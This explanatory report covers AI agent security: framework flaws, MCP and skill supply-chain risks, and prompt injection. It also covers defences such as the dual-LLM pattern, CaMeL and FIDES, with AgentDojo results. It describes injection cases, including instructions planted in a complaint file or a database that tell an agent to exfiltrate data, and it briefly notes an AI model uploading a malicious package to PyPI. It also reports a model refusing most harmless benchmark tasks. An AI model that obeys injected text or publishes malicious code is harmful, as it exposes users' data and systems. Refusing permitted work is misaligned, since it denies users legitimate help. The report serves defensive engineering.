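Developers also run a lot of code that they never chose directly. For example, Langflow comes with a web framework called Hono. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, notes that IBM's October bulletin also lists three flaws in Hono. Anyone who installed Langflow had those flaws too, perhaps without knowing that Langflow used Hono. Security specialists call this outside code, and the services that deliver it, the software supply chain.

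A package can also be deliberately harmful, like the one that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI. Trent recommends pinning every package to an exact version instead of automatically accepting the latest one, and keeping a list of components so that a company can quickly find machines running a vulnerable version.

Pinning a package's version prevents unexpected changes but also keeps old flaws in place. Langflow released versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 on October 22, but only 1.13.0 contains the October fixes. A company that accepted only updates within the 1.12 series would have installed the newest 1.12 release and remained vulnerable.

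MCP servers are harder to keep at a fixed version because many run on someone else's computer. The operator can change what a tool does without changing its name, and reviewing the agent's files won't reveal the change. A company's own MCP servers are also a risk because they often act with their own credentials, so a stranger who can call a tool may be able to read a database without having its password. Trent notes that the protocol doesn't enforce authentication and leaves it to whoever builds the server. It also says that researchers have repeatedly found servers on the internet that let anyone use their tools, including some that run shell commands, but it gives no count.

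Trent advises listing every MCP server that the company's agents can reach, allowing only approved ones, and requiring a login on any that others can reach over a network. Servers for local use should accept connections only from the same machine. Even with these precautions, the software that starts the servers can be vulnerable. IBM reported a flaw rated 8.8 in which Langflow failed to filter out dangerous options when it started MCP servers in Docker containers. A logged-in attacker could read or change files on the host machine.

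A malicious skill can do harm even if the framework has no flaw, because the agent follows the skill's instructions and runs its scripts with the agent's own permissions. A reviewer can read a script to see which files it opens, but instructions are harder to judge. "Send the log to support" could be a normal troubleshooting step or a way to steal customer data, depending on what the log contains and who receives it.

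Any count of malicious skills in a marketplace such as OpenClaw's depends heavily on the definition of "malicious". A scanner that flags every skill that reads a password will include legitimate email skills, which need one, while a reviewer who counts only skills caught stealing data will miss those that fetch their harmful part later. OpenClaw can also rewrite its own skills, so approval at installation covers only the text that existed at the time.

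### Open code and late updates

Outsiders found many of these flaws. Horizon3.ai reported the first one in the code checker, Trend Micro found others in Langflow and Flowise, and the security company Tenable found one in Langflow's file uploads. GitLab lists another Flowise flaw found with help from Claude Code.

Attackers can also read open code and use AI tools. After a fix comes out, they can compare the two versions to find what changed. The published flaws are therefore not enough to tell whether open frameworks are less safe than closed ones. On October 29, IBM published records for another 29 flaws in Langflow. The number might reflect poor code, a thorough search, or both. A closed product with as many flaws could have a much shorter public list.

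Outside reports also help only if the maintainers act on them. The Zero Day Initiative waited almost six months before publishing the flaw in the code checker, and still had no fix to announce. Tenable reported the upload flaw in January 2026, and version 1.9.0 fixed it. The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again* says the fix took six months, but CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates that version to April 14, about three months after the report. If CrowdSec's date is right, users who installed 1.9.0 promptly had the fix about five weeks before an attacker used the flaw on VulnCheck's decoy on May 20.

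Many users don't update promptly. Between August 19 and 31, 2026, CrowdSec recorded 275 internet addresses trying to exploit a flaw that Langflow had fixed at least four months earlier, in version 1.7.1. The flaw let strangers read files on the server, including the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login sessions. An attacker who already had that key could keep creating valid sessions after the update, so CrowdSec tells operators to replace the key as well.

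Updating can also be disruptive. Langflow 1.13 turns off automatic login, so operators who rely on it must set up password sign-in before updating or risk being locked out. The Hacker News warns that deleting and reinstalling Langflow to get back in can permanently remove the agents built in it. A small shop could easily put off the update until after a busy season.

### What official guidance recommends

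CISA's standard instruction is to apply the vendor's fix or stop using the product. The agency set a deadline of May 26, 2025 for the first Langflow flaw, three weeks after listing it, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248*. The same entry lists the flaw's use in ransomware campaigns as "Unknown", although Trent states that attackers did use it that way.

For CVE-2026-9198, CISA also refers to its forensic triage requirements, which cyber.trackr.live reproduces in *IBM Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability*. An operator therefore has to consider whether someone broke in before the update. In *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore likewise told users to update immediately.

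A flaw's absence from CISA's catalog is poor evidence that its repair can wait. At the end of October 2026, the catalog listed six Langflow flaws, while VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on 13. The catalog also lacked two of the three flaws used in the 15,000 attacks on decoys. An operator who fixed only the listed flaws would have left the server open to attacks that were already common.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of ten main risks for agentic applications. Securityv0 classifies the April Flowise flaw under ASI05, unexpected code execution. Supply-chain weaknesses fall under ASI04. Developers can use these categories to check that a review has covered both the code an agent runs and where that code comes from, but not to determine whether a particular server is vulnerable.

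Some precautions help even against flaws that nobody has reported. Holm Security recommends taking Langflow off the public internet and putting it behind a private network or a login-protected proxy, which would have kept strangers away from the code checker whenever it was vulnerable. Trent recommends giving each server credentials with as few rights as possible. If the web shop's agent only needs to read orders, its database password shouldn't also allow refunds.

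If a vulnerable server has been exposed to the internet, Holm Security advises its owner to assume that someone broke in and to replace the administrator key, cloud credentials, AI service keys and SSH keys (used for remote logins). For the shop, that also means changing the database password, because an attacker who copied it in May could still use it after the shop installs version 1.13.0.

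## Designs that keep untrusted text from steering the agent

Langflow's developers could fix its code checker by rewriting the faulty lines. Prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction, is harder to fix. In the web shop, the customer's complaint in `report.txt` might end with a request to email the order database to a stranger. The harness puts the standing instructions, the task and the file into one prompt, which the model reads as a single stream of tokens.

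### Why a patch can't fix it

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never executes the text. A model has no separate channel for untrusted text. It predicts the next token from everything in the prompt, whoever wrote it.

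Model makers can train a model to prioritize the user's instructions, and developers can mark outside text as data. Both make an attack less likely to work, but neither rules it out. Filters for known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword the request.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks there may never be a complete fix and tells developers to limit the damage instead. One simple rule is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. After reading a stranger's complaint, the shop's agent could then do only what the shop would let that stranger do.

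### Documentation that pointed to the wrong code

Agents readily act on text they find, as a case from September 2026 shows. Many software companies publish a file called `llms.txt`, a short product guide for AI agents that often includes installation commands. Researchers at Pandex, an Israeli startup, checked these files on 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. According to a press report quoted in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026), 120 of the files pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

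The researchers registered a handful of those names and published packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. A machine at a Fortune 500 company ran one within an hour, and a few dozen more machines followed. Records of what started each installation showed that Claude, Codex and Hermes (an agent from Nous Research) were involved. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* adds that the team found one case where someone had already done this with real malware.

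This had the same cause as prompt injection, in that text the agent reads determines what it runs, but it wasn't prompt injection in the strict sense. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, points out that the instructions were harmless when the companies wrote them and became dangerous only when someone else could claim the name. Even a model that recognised every malicious instruction would therefore have found none here.

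### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed keeping all untrusted text away from the model that can use tools. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and can trigger tools. A "quarantined" model reads emails, web pages and other outside text, but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

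If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model outputs an instruction to fetch it. The controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`. When the privileged model then outputs an instruction to summarize `$VAR1`, the controller inserts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and displays it when the privileged model instructs it to. Because the privileged model handles only the variable names, a command hidden in the email can distort the summary but can't send or delete anything.

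The controller may pass on an answer from the quarantined model if it can check that the answer is one of a fixed set of values, such as "complaint" or "order". It must never pass on free text, which could contain another injection.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. It also treats whatever the user enters as trusted, including text copied from an attacker's page.

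### Six patterns and what they give up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that prevent untrusted text from triggering harmful actions once an agent has read it. Each does so by giving up some of the agent's flexibility.

| Pattern | What the program forbids | What an injection can still change | What the agent can no longer do |
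|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Returning the results of actions to the model | Nothing through those results | React to what an action finds |
| Plan, then execute | Adding tool calls after the model has made its plan | The content of planned calls, such as an email's text | Add a step because of something it read |
| Map-reduce | Letting the model that reads a document use harmful tools or return free text | The answer about that one document | Weigh documents against each other while reading them |
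| Two models | Showing untrusted text to the model with tools | The values stored under the variable names | Plan from the content of a document |
| Code, then execute | Departing from a program written in advance | The values the program passes along | Handle a case the program didn't anticipate |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's wording in the prompt after it has served its purpose | The first step, such as a database query | Take the original wording into account in its answer |

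An action selector matches a request in ordinary language to one of a fixed set of actions. For example, a customer-service agent might choose between linking to the last order and opening the password settings, without ever reading the result of the action.

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model call examines each document. Suppose the shop wants its agent to email this month's invoices to the accountants. Each call reads one file and returns only whether it is an invoice. Text in a malicious file can cause the file to be included, but an attacker could have achieved that by sending a real invoice.

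Context minimisation can also protect against the user. A customer asking for the price of a car might add text designed to get a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes the offer.

These designs suit narrow jobs best. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply them to ten kinds of application, and for a software engineering agent they use only the two-model pattern. A bug-fixing agent has to read code, error messages and documentation to find out what to do next, and most of the patterns don't allow that.

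### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is the most developed version of the code-then-execute pattern, and it corrects a weakness in the two-model pattern. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, introduces CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the weakness with an example from the paper, in which a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

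In the two-model pattern, the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, so an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different address. The agent then carries out the privileged model's unaltered plan correctly, but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL starts in much the same way. The privileged model reads only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

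```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
name = quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these labels as recording where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their origins, so `address`, which is computed from the untrusted `notes`, is also untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels.

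One possible policy allows an email only if the recipient may already read the attachment. What someone who edits the notes can achieve then depends on what they change:

- If they replace Bob's address with their own, the policy stops the email, because they have no right to read the document.
- If they change the document's name to another file that Bob may read, the email goes out and Bob gets the wrong document.
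- If they write an instruction to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because the program contains no call that deletes files.

The policy can also block a legitimate request. Bob may have asked for the document because he has no access to it. The system can then ask the user to approve the email, but this brings back the weaknesses of approval prompts. The user has to notice if the address on the screen isn't Bob's.

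Control-flow integrity is the part of this protection that doesn't depend on policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as confining a run to a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches, and untrusted data may determine which one the program takes. In a program that contains "if the complaint mentions a crash, notify the developers", an attacker can trigger the notification but can't add a new kind of action.

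### Labels in an ordinary agent loop

CaMeL needs the whole program before the agent reads anything. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible Microsoft system that keeps the ordinary agent loop but labels every message in the history.

Labels combine according to fixed rules. Anything computed from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then for a value *z* made from *x* and *y*,

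*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Cleo may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can read the contents, but doing so makes its context untrusted, and the policy then blocks tools that require a trusted context. Until then, those tools remain available.

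Some tasks require the agent to act on the content of untrusted text. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking three emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns only yes or no to the main model. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the harness passes to the calendar. An attacker can still create a false meeting, but can't use the yes-or-no answer to send the main model a new instruction.

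### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database also contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

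The database agent and the coordinator both followed their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the injected instruction and added the extra email to its program. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because data untrusted in one agent became trusted in the next.

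They also prove that in any system where agents call other agents as tools and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence a plan. The proof assumes only that agents can return a tool's result and use one result in a later call.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, resembles a parameterised query. Each request between agents separates an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, from variables, which that model does not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This prevents the attack for agents arranged in a tree, but Peters-Gill and colleagues leave agents that share memory or exchange messages freely to future work.

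The interpreter has a known gap, which Multi-CaMeL inherits. Peters-Gill and colleagues report it from work by Garby and colleagues. A program might set `urgent` to false and change it to true only if a complaint contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the program skips that line and `urgent` keeps its trusted label, although the complaint's author determined its value.

### Results on AgentDojo

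Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. The benchmark also plants instructions in the data that tools return, to try to make the agent carry out one of about 35 attacker goals, such as sending someone a link. With a good defence, the agent completes many of the ordinary tasks and few attacks succeed.

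Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 combinations of task and attack on each model. They used CaMeL without policies, so the table shows the effect of the program structure alone.

| Model | Tasks solved without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
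| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, and every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL involved boundary laundering. Models solved fewer tasks with these defenses, but the drop was much smaller for the newest models. With ordinary CaMeL, GPT-5.5's task score fell by 13 points and GPT-4.1's by 40.

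Fable 5's scores are hard to interpret because it often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like a security test. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that it refused 52 of the 97 tasks, but also that it solved 67 without CaMeL. These counts total more than 97, possibly because the 52 includes every task it refused in any of the three settings. It solved 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

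The loss in task performance doesn't always shrink as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, standard CaMeL reduced Fable 5's score from 88.4% to 67.0% and GPT-5.5's from 87.5% to 82.1%. Most failures on the two benchmarks came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can't unless its program already allowed for it.

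Policies further reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL with its policies on let 0.4% of attacks through and solved 40.4% of tasks, while the same agent without a defence let 28.3% through and solved 87.0%. Both papers present rival systems, so their researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL to perform well.

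Nikolaou and colleagues had no such motive, since their system builds on CaMeL. They ran 97 tasks on Claude Haiku 4.5 without any attacks, and CaMeL completed 49. In 22 tasks, the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system. In another 17, both systems blocked the plan. Stronger models may write better plans, but they can't help when the policy forbids what the user asked for.

Willison quotes the original paper's claim that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". The later tests support this claim for blocking attacks but not for completing users' tasks.

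FIDES also blocks attacks but completes fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policies and none once the policies were on. Averaged over the four kinds of software, the ordinary agent solved 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES with policies solved 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's lead under policies grew from eight points to 16. Costa and colleagues had marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, whereas a developer with a real system has to choose the labels without knowing where an attack will come from.

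There is less evidence on speed and developer effort. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls. As with other code actions, developers also have to document exactly what each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest job that developers do once per set of tools.

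### Limits of the guarantees

Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which Debenedetti and colleagues list as a weakness of CaMeL. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do it well. A policy that is too loose lets attacks through, and one that is too strict blocks useful work or requires approval so often that people stop reading the requests.

CaMeL also checks each call separately, so it can't easily express rules about a whole run. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that may disconnect a computer from the network only after requesting approval. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a set of states and checks every possible path before anything runs. In its notation, a slightly simplified version of the rule is

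**AG**(isolate ⇒ approval requested),

which means that on all paths, at every point, the agent isolates a computer only if it has already requested approval. CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans in one test, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers had designed the plans to show this difference. The rule also requires only a request. The "safe" plan in the test isolates the computer without checking the answer, so it is safe only if the approval tool itself stops the run after a refusal.

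Even a good policy can permit an action based on false data. For example, an attacker's email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. This can also happen without an attacker. In AssetOpsBench, some agents that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones, and the coordinating agent's program continued as if it had the requested data.

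The program structure alone would not stop the `llms.txt` case either. If a user asks an agent to install a product by following its documentation, the plan already includes an installation, and the documentation supplies the package's name. A policy could stop this by allowing only packages on an approved list, but the company would have to maintain that list.

Some plans have to depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks this way, including over 40% of those in banking and Slack. A request to complete today's to-do list is an extreme case, because the list contains the instructions. A developer can let the quarantined model choose from a short menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. This works only if the developer can write the menu in advance, and an attacker can still influence which action the model chooses.

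### Training models to resist instead

Some current models resist AgentDojo's attacks well without these designs. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, about 14 of 949 attacks succeeded against Fable 5, none against GPT-5.5, and more than a third against the older GPT-4.1. Adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 stopped no further attacks and reduced the number of tasks it solved.

These attacks were fixed in advance, however, and a real attacker can keep adjusting the text until an attack works. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as general immunity, citing a 2026 paper on a large public competition in which at least some attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested.

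Small failure rates also matter more in security than in most testing, because an attacker can keep trying. With no successes in 949 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 33% of the time. At Fable 5's 1.5%, the figure would be 78%. By contrast, if a CaMeL program contains no deletion and the interpreter works correctly, no wording in the meeting notes can add one.

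Training is still useful inside these designs. No policy can ensure that a quarantined model returns Bob's real address and the document he asked for, but a model trained to ignore the attacker's text is more likely to do so.
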